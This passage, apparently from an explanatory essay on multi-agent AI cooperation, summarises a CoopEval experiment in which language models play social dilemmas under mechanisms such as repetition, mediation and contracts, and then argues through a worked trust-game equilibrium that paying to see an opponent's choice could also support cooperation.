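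For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models become more common.

| | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the history of past partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
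| Reputation, with only the opponent's own history | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in a demanding kind of equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can do so only if another round is likely enough. The differences in the table therefore reflect both what each mechanism makes possible and how well the models used it. Defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium.

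The two mechanisms with the highest average scores rely on outside commitment. A contract works only if something enforces the payments, and a mediator has to follow its published plan. The experiment guaranteed both, so the players didn't have to arrange them. Repetition needs no such enforcement, and it did almost as well once selection had removed the less successful models. If Alice and Bobble could find someone to enforce a contract that penalised theft, they wouldn't need evaluation.

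The ranking may not hold for other versions of the same mechanisms. Tewolde warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each. Reputation may have done badly because the models had no shared standard for judging an opponent's history, and voting on the terms may have helped mediation and contracts. Newer models may also use the mechanisms differently.

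*CoopEval* doesn't test evaluation. Tewolde and colleagues leave for future work both simulation and games between programs that read each other's code, so their results don't show whether evaluation would have done better or worse than contracts.

They also set aside leader-follower commitment, arguing that defecting remains the better choice even when one player commits first. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma but not of their trust game. If the second player commits to cooperating, the first player earns 10 by trusting and 6 by not trusting. The first player therefore trusts, and both get 10 instead of the 4 they get when neither cooperates.

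Evaluation should therefore help in this game too, and the same experiment could test the theory's prediction. If the first player could pay 0.5 to see the second player's choice, the payoffs imply an equilibrium in which the first player pays to look 62.5% of the time and the second defects 12.5% of the time. If the first player could commit to looking slightly more than 62.5% of the time, the second should stop defecting.
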